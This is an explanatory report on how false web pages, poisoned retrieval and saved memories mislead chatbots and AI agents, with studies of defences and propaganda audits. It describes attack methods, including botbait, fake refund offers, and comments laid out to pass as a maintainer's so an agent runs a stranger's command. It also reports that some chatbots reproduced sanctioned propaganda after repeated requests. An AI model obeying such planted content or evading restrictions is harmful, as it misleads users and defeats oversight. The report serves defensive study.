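Many people openly write pages for chatbots to find. A company that sells water filters might publish a page titled "Is your tap water safe?", with a short, direct answer and a list of its products. Making a page easy to find isn't deceptive, but a reranker scores the same clear answer highly whether it comes from a health agency or a company selling filters, and the user may see only the chatbot's summary.

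Google's spam update of 24 June 2026 extended its rules to attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in its search results, according to Truelogic. The rules will be hard to enforce because a paid recommendation in a forum can be worded exactly like a sincere one. The Cornell researchers found no reliable defence that did not also make the results worse for users.

States can afford to publish on a much larger scale. Investigators have found chatbots citing articles from the Pravda network, for example. Deduplication makes much of the network's volume useless for training, but volume still helps in search, because each article may be the best match for some narrow question that few other sites cover. If the search engine fails to recognise copies, the same article on different sites could also take up several of the five places, and the model would process the copies as independent sources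 that agreed.

### When true and false passages arrive together

Retrieval often returns accurate and false pages together. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested how models handle this with 100 factual questions, some about common misconceptions. Without documents, GPT-4o answered 74 correctly and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Yigit-Sert then gave the models three passages per question and told them to choose the most reliable information if the passages disagreed. The accurate passages came from Wikipedia, and a language model wrote the false ones.

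The table shows how often each model got a question wrong after answering it correctly without documents.

| Passages in the context | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three from Wikipedia | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two from Wikipedia, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One from Wikipedia, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

For example, one of the models originally answered that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, but changed the number to 97 billion when its context included false passages. In other cases, a model kept its original answer. It correctly said that Harvard University is older than Newton's laws of motion even when all three passages were false.

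Surprisingly, the models lost more than a third of their correct answers with Wikipedia alone, without any false passage. Yigit-Sert suggests that the automatic search sometimes returned incomplete or irrelevant text. Losses beyond this baseline are therefore a better measure of the damage from false passages. With one false passage in three, each model lost only three more correct answers, which could easily be chance. With three false passages, GPT-4o lost 14 more and Llama lost seven more.

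This comparison may understate how often the models adopted false claims. Yigit-Sert also rated the confidence of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite). GPT-4o's wrong answers scored 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three from Wikipedia. Since the maximum is 2, the wrong answers based on Wikipedia must have averaged 0.4 or less, so many of them were probably vague rather than false. The wrong answers based on false passages were mostly definite, which makes them more likely to mislead a user.

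The models in this experiment had already learned the correct answers, which made the attacker's task relatively hard. But a model is unlikely to have learned anything about one town's water test, so it can only compare a false page with the other pages it retrieves.

### False content as an attack

Research on hostile web pages has focused on hidden instructions. Schlichtkrull (2025) argues in *Attacks by Content* that attackers don't need them. Suppose an AI agent is looking for cheap airline tickets. One website offers tickets for £100 and tells the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. Another charges the same price and falsely promises a 90% refund. Either can get the agent to buy. A detector for hidden commands could catch the first website, but the second contains only an offer that an honest seller could make in the same words.

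Schlichtkrull calls the false offer an attack by content. The model has to work out which retrieved pages are credible, and their wording is little help. Developers cannot solve the problem by training models to resist persuasion in general, since a model that rejected every retrieved page would be useless for finding a ticket price or reading the news.

Schlichtkrull invented 60 situations in which an agent doing research for a user finds a misleading document. Each of 19 models had to decide whether to include the document in its summary. On average, the models included 88.6% of the documents. Claude Sonnet 4 included the fewest, 61.7%, and three models each included 98.3%.

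The subject made a large difference. The models included 99.5% of the documents about fake charities but 71.4% of those about finance. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all ten health documents and accepted all ten about charities. Larger models did not consistently reject more documents. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights included 78.3% of them, and the version with 405 billion included 95.0%.

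These percentages probably overstate how gullible the models are. There were no accurate documents for comparison, so a model that included everything just to be thorough would look gullible. A summary can also mention a claim without endorsing it. Because the situations were fictional, the models could not have known from their training that a particular charity didn't exist. But real users may face the same difficulty with a new charity after a disaster, when they want to donate quickly and little reliable information is available.

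"Attack" is a loose term for some of this material. Schlichtkrull's classification includes honest mistakes, such as rumours, as well as satire, deliberate disinformation and "botbait", disinformation designed for AI agents. Early examples of botbait come from online marketplaces, where people have posted fake listings that warn human buyers away but can still fool automated ones. The model may respond to a rumour and to botbait in the same way, so a defence that relies on detecting bad intentions would miss many false claims.

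### False claims in saved memory

If an assistant saves memories between conversations, a false page it finds in one conversation can affect later ones. Suppose the assistant finds the false blog post, tells the user that the town's water is unsafe, and saves the note "Lives in a town with contaminated water." The blogger corrects the post a week later, but the note stays in memory. When the user asks for a soup recipe in the autumn, the assistant recommends bottled water because of the note.

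In the later conversation, the attacker no longer needs a search to retrieve the misleading text. The software takes the note from the user's own memory file, where it competes with very few others, and some assistants put all their notes into every conversation. The note may also have lost its link to the blog post. The model could then mistake it for something the user said, and there is usually good reason to believe what a user says.

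As a rough comparison, the model in Sutradhar and Roger's experiments acted on 30% of the false facts in its standing instructions before any special training. A model might be more likely to act on a note about local water, because the note is plausible and the model knows nothing that contradicts it. If the note has no source, the model also can't tell the user where the claim came from.

There is less evidence on memory than on search. Yang and colleagues mention AgentPoison, a 2024 attack on agents' memories and document collections, but it works only when the user's request contains a trigger. Schlichtkrull discusses memory only briefly. He compares it to advertising, where companies spend heavily on impressions that influence a purchase much later, and expects attackers to make similar efforts with agents.

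Removing the blog post from the search index would not remove the note. The provider might not know which users' assistants had read the post unless it had recorded the source of each note. Users can delete a false note if their assistant lets them view its memory, but they would first have to suspect that the advice about bottled water came from that memory.

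## Safeguards between retrieval and the answer

The company that runs a chatbot can choose which pages its software searches and how the model uses them, and it can change these choices without retraining the model. If the company learns that a blog contains false claims about a town's water, it can stop the chatbot from using that blog within minutes.

### Which sources the software searches

The strictest safeguard is a closed index of approved sources. A hospital, for example, could let its assistant search only the hospital's own guidelines and a few medical journals. An outsider's blog post then can't reach the model, but the assistant also can't answer questions the approved sources don't cover. Approved sources can also be wrong. The article that treated bixonimania as a real condition appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

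A general chatbot has to search the open web, but the company can use a blocklist to drop any search result from a listed site before the model processes it. Unlike a blocklist for training data, this one is easy to correct and can depend on the question. For example, the software could exclude the Pravda network's websites from answers about Ukraine but still retrieve them for someone studying propaganda. Otherwise the two kinds of blocklist have the same gaps, such as missing false comments on respectable sites.

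Some defences work on the collection of documents before anyone asks a question. In *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe one system that includes a source's authority in its search score and another that uses clustering to filter suspicious documents out of the database.

### Ranking by reliability

In July 2026, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a simple way to favour trustworthy sources:

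score = similarity to the question × reliability prior

The reliability prior is a number the researchers assigned to each type of source. It is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government sources, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts, 0.35 for unknown sources and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The table applies these values to the invented search about the town's water, assuming the laboratory belongs to the government.

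| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town's page on paying water bills | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Third to first |
| Newspaper report on the water test | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | Stays second |
| Laboratory's table of results | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.44 | Fourth to third |
| Blog post with the false claim | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 | First to fourth |

The newspaper report moves above the blog post, as intended. But the page about bills ranks first, because the prior raises its score based on its publisher, even though the page doesn't answer the question. The software would still need another check for relevance.

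Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method on 120 health documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. For each of ten questions, the software returned five documents. The share that was relevant rose from 48% to 72%, but the number of misleading documents among the 50 returned fell only from 16 to 14, which could easily be chance. The number fell for four questions and rose for two.

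The test also favoured the method because the researchers knew each document's source type and had given all the misleading documents low-rated types. On the web, software would have to work out each page's source type, and the owner of a false page can make it look like a news site. The researchers acknowledge that a false label could let a document avoid the penalty entirely.

An optional step raises a document's prior when the three documents most similar to it come from reliable sources. This had only a marginal effect in the test, and it could help an attacker. Documents on the same topic can be similar even when they disagree, so a false page about a vaccine may closely resemble accurate papers about it. Under the researchers' formula, three peer-reviewed documents nearly identical to an AI-generated page would raise the page's prior from 0.30 to almost 0.59, above that of an ordinary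 blog.

### Judging individual claims

Software can also try to judge what a document states. *ReliableRAG*, published in August 2026 by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, breaks documents into short statements with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Donald Duck – creation year – 1934". A language model rates each statement's credibility from 0 to 10. The software then combines this rating with the statement's relevance to the question:

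reliability = α × relevance + (1 − α) × credibility

The researchers got the most balanced results with α at 0.4, which gives credibility slightly more weight. The software links the best statements into chains because the test questions required combining facts from several documents.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method in two settings. In the ideal setting, every document from Wikipedia got a credibility score of 10 and every planted document got a 1. In the other, a language model estimated the scores. The table shows the share of Llama 3 8B's answers that exactly matched the correct answer on three sets of questions.

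| Method | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval, nothing planted | 49.9% | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary retrieval, one planted document | 19.3% | 12.5% | 3.3% |
| ReliableRAG, perfect scores | 53.4% | 45.4% | 29.1% |
| ReliableRAG, estimated scores | 40.3% | 29.9% | 19.5% |
| Removal of low-scoring documents, estimated scores | 38.6% | 23.4% | 15.3% |

Most of the problem is finding out which documents are false. Accuracy was 10 to 16 percentage points lower with estimated scores than with perfect ones. No real company has perfect scores. The researchers had them only because they had planted the false documents themselves. With perfect scores, even a simple method works well. On HotPotQA, when the model was told each document's perfect score, it answered 48.4% of questions correctly, almost as many as when nothing was planted.

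A variant of ReliableRAG that gives the model the original documents instead of the short statements depended even more on accurate scores. It did best on HotPotQA with perfect scores, at 55.1%, but fell to 32.3% with estimated ones, below simple removal.

The estimated scores are still useful, since ReliableRAG did far better with them under attack than ordinary retrieval did. A stronger model might estimate credibility more accurately. But the planted documents were about subjects covered by Wikipedia, which models usually know from training, and models are less likely to know the result of one town's water test.

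Other filters look for documents that disagree with the rest of the search results. According to Tran and colleagues, these filters rely on planted documents often being inconsistent with the other evidence. This works when one false page appears among nine accurate ones. If most of the results are copies of the false page, the filter could remove the accurate ones instead.

### Answering from each document separately

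Another approach limits how much any one document can affect the answer, so the software doesn't have to identify the false ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called RobustRAG. The model answers the question from each document separately, so a false document can corrupt only the answer based on it, and RobustRAG then combines the answers.

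For multiple-choice questions, the software takes a majority vote. Planted documents cannot change the result if

votes for the leading answer − votes for the runner-up > number of planted documents

where the votes come only from the genuine documents that remain in the search results.

Suppose a search for the town's water test returns ten genuine pages. Nine state that the water passed, and one mistakenly states that it failed. Each planted page displaces the lowest-ranked genuine page, but the mistaken page ranks high enough to stay.

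| Planted pages | Genuine votes for "passed" | Genuine votes for "failed" | Lead | Result if all planted pages vote "failed" | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 9 to 1, "passed" | Yes |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 8 to 2, "passed" | Yes |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 7 to 3, "passed" | Yes |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 to 4, "passed" | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 to 5, tie | No |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 to 4, "failed" | No |

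The guarantee no longer holds once there are four planted pages. If all ten genuine documents were correct, it would hold until there were five. It fails sooner in a data void. If only three genuine pages mention the test and the model answers "I don't know" for the others, three planted pages are enough for a tie.

Open-ended answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. Another version builds the answer one token at a time, adding up the probabilities that the model gives each possible next token when answering from each document, and normally picking the token with the highest total.

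Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google search results per question, one of them planted. On one set of 100 short-answer questions, a PoisonedRAG attack made the small model Mistral 7B give the attacker's answer 80% of the time with ordinary retrieval. RobustRAG's keyword version reduced this to 15% and got 72% of the questions right. The researchers could guarantee a correct answer for only 38% of the questions, because a guarantee has to hold against any text an attacker could plant. Calculating the guarantee requires the correct answer and documents known to be genuine. A company can therefore estimate how often the guarantee holds, but can't tell whether it covers the answer a user is reading.

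Tests of such methods often assume few planted documents. By default, the tests in *PRA-RAG*, which presents a July 2026 method that samples small groups of the retrieved texts and combines them, plant one text in eight. But without a reranker, PoisonedRAG often filled at least four of the five retrieval places, which is too many for any vote to overcome.

RobustRAG also works less well when the answer depends on combining documents. If one page gives the amount of lead in the town's water and another gives the legal limit, neither page alone is enough to tell whether the water is over the limit. RobustRAG can put several documents in each group, but a false page then affects the whole group.

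*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers to choose documents rather than counting them as votes. It checks every pair of answers for contradictions and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. The model then answers from the full text of the chosen documents, which loses less information than working from keywords.

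This method also has a guarantee, but with stricter conditions. At most a fifth of the documents can be planted, there must be enough documents, and the program that detects contradictions must make few mistakes. The program the researchers chose scored about 91% on an ordinary test but 70.2% on a deliberately difficult one.

The two teams disagree about whether to trust search rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that high positions are hard to fake, because search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues treat rankings as unreliable because attackers can manipulate them. Xiang's team seems to have the better case on false comments, because a comment on a popular page benefits from the page's existing rank.

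### Fact-checking and the problem of copies

All these methods rely on the documents the search has already returned. Schlichtkrull proposes that AI agents look for more evidence, as human fact-checkers do. The agent would choose which claims are worth checking, search for evidence about them, investigate the sources, decide what to accept, and explain the decision to the user. It could also search databases of existing fact-checks, which is effective because misleading claims are often repeated.

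Schlichtkrull tested the idea in the experiment with 60 misleading documents. Each of the 19 models judged every document with no extra information, with a sentence refuting it, with a critical description of its source, and with both. The table shows the average share of documents that the models included in their summaries.

| Extra information | Misleading documents included |
|---|---|
| None | 88.6% |
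| Fact-check | 39.0% |
| Warning about the source | 15.0% |
| Both | 4.7% |

The warning about the source helped more than the refutation. But Schlichtkrull had prepared the fact-checks and warnings in advance, and they were always correct, much like the ideal setting in the ReliableRAG tests. The leading automated systems correctly verify only 60% to 65% of real claims, according to Schlichtkrull, and attackers can also plant false evidence for them to find. The experiment included no accurate documents, so it didn't measure how often a mistaken warning would make a model reject the truth.

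A fact-checker also has to work out whether its sources are independent. Suppose a report of a failed water test is twice as likely to appear when the water failed as when it passed. Each independent report then doubles the odds that the water failed, so three of them multiply the odds by eight. Fifty copies of one report only double the odds, because the copies would exist whether the original was right or wrong. A checker that treated them as independent would multiply the odds by 2^50, or about a quadrillion.

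RobustRAG has the same weakness because it counts documents rather than original sources. If six results are copies of one false article and four are independent accurate reports, the false answer wins by six votes to four. If the software first groups the copies and gives them one vote, the true answer wins by four to one.

Software can easily detect exact copies and often lightly edited ones. A rewritten article is harder to trace, especially if it doesn't mention the original. The journal article about bixonimania did cite one of the fake preprints, so a checker that followed the citation could have found that the two were not independent. Articles from honest publishers may not be independent either, since many newspapers may print the same news agency report.

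### Citations and tracing a bad answer

If a false claim gets through these checks, the user may still notice it by opening the cited page and finding that the claim about the water comes from a company selling filters. Citations are more useful when the answer also mentions disagreement between sources, which Schlichtkrull describes as good practice for human experts. Ten links to copies of one article may make a weak claim look well supported, so the software should trace the claim to its original source where it can.

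When someone reports a bad answer, the company needs to find out which document caused it. This is much easier than tracing a claim through a training corpus, because the model answered from perhaps five or ten documents instead of billions. The company needs a record of the question, the search queries and the exact text the model received, because the source page may have changed.

An investigator can remove one document at a time and ask the question again. If the false answer disappears when the blog post is removed, the post probably caused it. This fails when two documents contain the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the other, so the investigator has to remove both together. Tran and colleagues describe more advanced tools, including RAGForensics and AttnTrace. RAGForensics uses search rankings and how much the answer changes, while AttnTrace uses signals from inside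 the model to reduce the computation needed.

The investigation comes too late for the user who has already received the answer, but it helps later users. Tran and colleagues call such methods "largely diagnostic rather than preventive". Once the company has found the page, it can block the page, search for copies, and use its records to identify other answers that relied on it.

### Delay, lost sources and who decides

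These safeguards make answers slower. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. Fact-checking requires extra searches, so Schlichtkrull recommends saving it for the claims that matter most. ReliableRAG avoids some of the delay by rating statements before anyone asks a question, but this isn't possible for a page the software has only just found.

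Favouring established sources also disadvantages new and small ones. With the priors that Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used, a new local website of unknown type with a similarity of 0.95 would score 0.33, slightly below the 0.34 for an established newspaper with a similarity of only 0.45. The local site may be the only one that covers the town's water. Voting has a similar effect, since several older pages that say there is no problem can outvote the first accurate report of one.

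Automated credibility judgements can repeat human prejudice. Schlichtkrull cites research in which journalists rated claims from male sources as more credible than those from female sources, and warns that automated fact-checkers could exclude marginalised people in the same way.

Someone also has to decide which sources count as reliable. A prior of 0.90 for all government sources would favour a health agency's website, but also governments that publish propaganda. Companies could reduce the risk of bias by publishing their criteria and letting site owners appeal. But publishing every detail would help attackers imitate a trusted source, so companies may have good reason to keep some technical signals private.

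### Limits for assistants that act and remember

An assistant that can spend money or send messages needs limits on what a false page can make it do. One way to set these limits, called data-flow tracking, is to label each piece of data with its origin and keep the label as the data moves through the system. If the assistant summarises a web page, the summary is still labelled as web content. A rule can then allow web content to appear in an answer but not to determine who receives a payment.

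Rules like these would limit the harm from the website that falsely promises a 90% refund on airline tickets. The assistant could report the offer but couldn't act on it by buying a ticket. The software wouldn't need to determine whether the offer is true.

Labels that record who wrote each piece of text protect an agent only if the model interprets them correctly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied attacks that disguise untrusted data as trusted data. For example, a stranger's comment on a software project can contain text laid out like a second comment from the project's maintainer. The website correctly records the stranger as the author of all the text, but the model reads it as two comments. If the user has asked the agent to apply the maintainer's solution, the agent may run the stranger's command while appearing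 to do what the user wanted.

Most defences against hidden instructions separate instructions from data. Choi and colleagues found that they don't separate trusted data, such as an author's name, from untrusted data, such as the text of a comment. In simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and similar work, hidden instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time against an agent running GPT-5.2 with no added defence, compared with 49.1% for untrusted data disguised as trusted data. A filter trained to detect hidden instructions caught none of the 108 disguised-data attacks.

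| Defence | Disguised-data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in the names of data fields | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Rules limiting the agent's actions | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict data-flow tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

The random codes make it harder to fake a field such as "author", because the attacker doesn't know the code. They helped less when the agent processed a whole list. For example, an agent adding up a user's spending could still include a fake transaction that lacked the right code.

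Strict tracking stopped every attack because it also follows indirect influence. If the content of a web page determines whether the agent sends an email, the email gets the page's label even if it copies none of the page's words. Strict tracking also blocked so much legitimate work that the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks. A less strict version let 23.1% of the attacks through. The researchers attribute this to a programming error that removed labels when a model extracted information from a document.

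Asking the user to approve each action is not a reliable substitute. The three coding agents in the study asked for approval before running commands, but they used the false information to justify their requests. A user who was told that the "maintainer" had recommended a command would have had little reason to refuse.

Tracking also can't ensure that a research assistant's answers are true. The user wants information from the web, so a rule that kept all web content out of the answer would make the assistant useless. The assistant still needs the checks on sources and claims, and the labels limit the harm when those checks fail.

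Saved memory needs source labels too. The assistant could save "A blog post from 3 May claims that the town's water failed a safety test", with a link, instead of "Lives in a town with contaminated water". The software could then keep the note separate from facts the user has provided, and check the page again before giving advice based on the note. If the company later blocks the blog, it can find and delete every note that came from that blog.

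## Testing and monitoring what models say

Anyone can ask ChatGPT whether the town's water is safe, even though nobody outside OpenAI can read its training corpus. A behavioural audit is this kind of questioning done systematically.

### Ways to question a model

The simplest audit is to ask a model the same questions at regular intervals. Testers have to keep the wording and settings the same, and ask each question several times because a chatbot's answers vary. Answers based on a web search may also change because the web has changed, so it helps to run the questions with search turned off too. A fixed set of questions gradually becomes less useful, because propagandists move on to new stories and published questions can end up in the next model's training data along with the right answers. Testers can keep some questions secret and add new ones each month, but they should report results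 for the old and new questions separately.

Asking the same question in several languages can reveal a slant that is stronger in one of them, as Waight and colleagues found with questions about China. But worse answers in one language don't show that anyone planted misleading information. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) mentions an audit of questions about voting in the 2026 US election, in which every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish. The models may have done worse because they had less Spanish text about American voting rules to learn from. Testers therefore need to ask about other subjects too, to check whether the model is simply weaker in that language.

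A developer can also question a model before and after adding new data. Suppose it asks both versions 1,000 questions about different claims. The new version gets 20 wrong that the old one got right, and gets 5 right that the old one got wrong. If the 25 changes were random and equally likely to go either way, the chance of 20 or more being for the worse would be about 1 in 500. The update therefore probably made the model less accurate, but the comparison can't identify the documents responsible. If the developer changed several things at once, as OpenAI did in the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, the new data may not be the cause.

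Tests that ask each question only once miss answers that a model gives only when a user insists. In June and August 2026, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked chatbots to reproduce material from Russian state outlets under EU sanctions. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied and Meta AI refused, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). Google's Gemini and Vibe, from the French company Mistral, resisted at first but complied after repeated requests, so a test that asked only once could have counted them as refusing.

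A language model can conduct such conversations automatically by questioning another model. These interviews cover more than a fixed list of questions, but they can raise false alarms, as they did with the unpoisoned model in the Phantom Transfer audits. They are also harder to compare over time, because no two interviews are the same.

### Tracing a false answer to its source

Four tests help show whether a false answer came from the model's weights or from a retrieved page. One uses the training cutoff, the date of the newest material in the model's training data.

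| Test | Result that suggests the weights | Result that suggests retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with search off and on | False answer both times | False answer only with search on |
| Read the cited pages | No cited page contains the claim | A cited page states the claim |
| Compare the claim's date with the cutoff | None, because an older claim could have come by either route | The claim first appeared after the cutoff |
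| Ask the model to complete the source text | It continues the text almost word for word | None, because models can't recite most of what they trained on |

Turning search off is the most informative test of where a false claim came from, but the tester must also turn off saved memory. Otherwise, a note saved from an earlier search could make a retrieved claim seem to come from the weights. Even with both off, the model might have invented the false answer. A correct answer with search off doesn't prove that the weights don't contain the false claim, since the model may repeat it only when the question is worded differently.

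Citations do not reliably show which pages influenced an answer. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 14,000 real conversations with search-enabled models and found that the models frequently answered without crediting pages they had read. A false answer with no suspicious citation may therefore still have come from a retrieved page. A cited page may also have had no influence on the answer. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that chatbots often cite sources that contradict what they have just told the user.

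The name of a cited site may not reveal where its text came from. In *Talking points* (2025), Maristany de las Casas of the research group ISD describes an Azerbaijani website that reposted an article from the Russian state outlet RT. ChatGPT cited the repost when answering questions in Italian, Spanish and German about Ukrainian war crimes. A tester who compared the citations with a list of Russian sites would have missed the repost.

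Dates can be conclusive only for recent claims. Even then, the developer may have added newer material in post-training without announcing it, or an earlier version of the claim may have been on the web before the cutoff.

Outsiders can rarely run DFRLab's completion test on a commercial chatbot's base model. The test also needs a control, because if the model can complete similar articles published after its training cutoff, the text may simply be predictable.

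The tests are much more convincing together. If a chatbot gives the false answer about the town's water only when search is on, and cites the week-old blog post, there is little doubt that the answer came from that post.

### Three audits of Kremlin-linked claims

Audits of how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda have produced very different results. The best known is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chose 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread and wrote three prompts about each. One asked about the claim neutrally, one assumed it was true, and one tried to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safety rules. NewsGuard gave the 45 prompts to each of ten chatbots, which repeated the false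 claim in 33.55% of their answers, refuted it in 48.22%, and did neither in 18.22%.

Alyukov and colleagues ran a similar test on 22 April 2025, about seven weeks after NewsGuard published its results. They used five of NewsGuard's prompts, five of their own about obscure details from Pravda articles, and three about well-known falsehoods that reputable media had debunked. They gave each prompt to each of four chatbots eight times, four in Manchester and four in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim.

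Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits reporting high rates of propaganda in models' answers were too small. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they built software that generates questions from documented Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine. They used it to ask five models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per model per question. Even for questions about the Kremlin's own narratives, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

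| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Greene and Shapiro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | Preprint in May 2026, journal article in December 2026 |
| Chatbots or models | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Questions | 45, about 15 claims | 13 | 6,000 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | Nearly 90,000 |
| What counted as repetition | Stating the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirming the claim | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative |
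| Rate | 33.55% | 5% | Under 10% |

The two audits from 2025 had closer results for how often the chatbots linked to Pravda sites. NewsGuard found links to false Pravda stories in 56 answers, or 12%, and Alyukov and colleagues found links to the network in 34, or 8%. The chatbots seem to have retrieved Pravda pages about as often in both tests, so most of the disagreement between the audits comes from what the chatbots did with those pages and how the testers scored the answers.

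### Why the audits disagree

The choice of questions seems to matter most. Maristany de las Casas put 300 queries about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. Sources attributed to the Russian state were cited in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones, and 24% of answers to requests that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were of this last kind, which must have raised its overall rate.

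They can't explain all of it, however. President Zelensky had not banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the false claim that he had when NewsGuard asked why he did it. Four repeated the false claim that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump when NewsGuard asked whether they had. People could easily ask either question in good faith.

The subject of a question can matter even more than its wording. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test on topics with little or no mainstream coverage, in which Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers examined from each model. Greene and Shapiro's results come from the same year, so the age of the models is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two studies' results.

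Both results could be accurate. Suppose 1% of users' questions fall into data voids, where a chatbot gives a false answer 70% of the time, compared with 1% elsewhere:

overall rate = 0.01 × 70% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.7%

An audit of typical questions would report 1.7%, which is the better estimate of how often users receive falsehoods. An audit of data voids would report 70% and show where an attacker would have the best chance of succeeding.

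Scoring explains less of the difference between the audits from 2025. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. Under its published rules, NewsGuard does put refutations in a separate category, but it counts a claim as repeated when the chatbot only adds a caveat. About ten of the answers with Pravda links in the later audit presented the network's stories among "conflicting reports". Counting those as repetition would raise the repetition rate only from 5% to about 7%, although there may have been similar answers without Pravda links.

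A single score can also hide important differences between models. Greene and Shapiro separately measured whether models agreed with Kremlin narratives, presented the Kremlin's view without correction, and cited Kremlin-linked sites. ChatGPT rarely agreed with the narratives, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and Gemini never cited the sites.

The American think tank FDD (2026) counted only citations of state-aligned media and did not judge bias, saying there is no universal standard for it. Citations are easy to count, but an answer that links to a Pravda article to refute it counts the same as one that repeats its claims.

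Scoring claims as true or false misses other kinds of slant. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) examined answers about the war for features such as emotional manipulation and choice of place names. Models that seemed neutral in conventional tests still showed consistent leanings.

The date of a test matters because both the models and the web change. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026) reports that the best model from 2024 averaged 73.1 on a benchmark for resisting such propaganda, which would put it in the bottom third of models from 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, August 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A rate measured for one product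 may therefore not apply to another, even from the same company.

Even seven weeks could have changed the answers in 2025. By the time Alyukov and colleagues asked NewsGuard's five questions, NewsGuard had published its report and the companies had had time to respond. News coverage could also have started to fill the data voids, as it did for bixonimania. Nobody has tested how much this contributed.

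### Grooming or data voids

NewsGuard also presents its results as evidence that the Pravda network has succeeded in manipulating chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues reply that if LLM grooming had worked, chatbots should link to Pravda on all kinds of topics. In their test, 14 of the 34 answers with such links came from NewsGuard's prompts, 20 came from their own prompts about obscure details, and none came from the prompts about the three well-known falsehoods. They conclude that the chatbots cited Pravda because they found few other sources.

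This is good evidence that data voids matter, but weak evidence against grooming, because a publisher who floods the web would also succeed first where there is the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material on every subject, whereas someone exploiting data voids would concentrate on obscure ones. But a network that publishes on everything will fill many data voids without aiming at them. It could also intend to influence chatbots and succeed only on narrow topics.

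Neither audit provides much evidence about training. One chatbot in the NewsGuard test cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. As with bixonimania, the short gap suggests that the chatbot found the article through search rather than training. NewsGuard's warnings about Pravda text in training data may still be right, but its audit did not test them.

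### Citations of a sanctioned organisation

In July 2026, the British think tank Demos reported on the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian operation that poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, Miller, Perry and Devine took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They wrote prompts about these claims in English, French and German for models from five companies.

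*AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that the models gave 3,000 answers. In 16.6% of them, the model endorsed the foundation's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated its reporting as a legitimate part of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least once, according to *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026).

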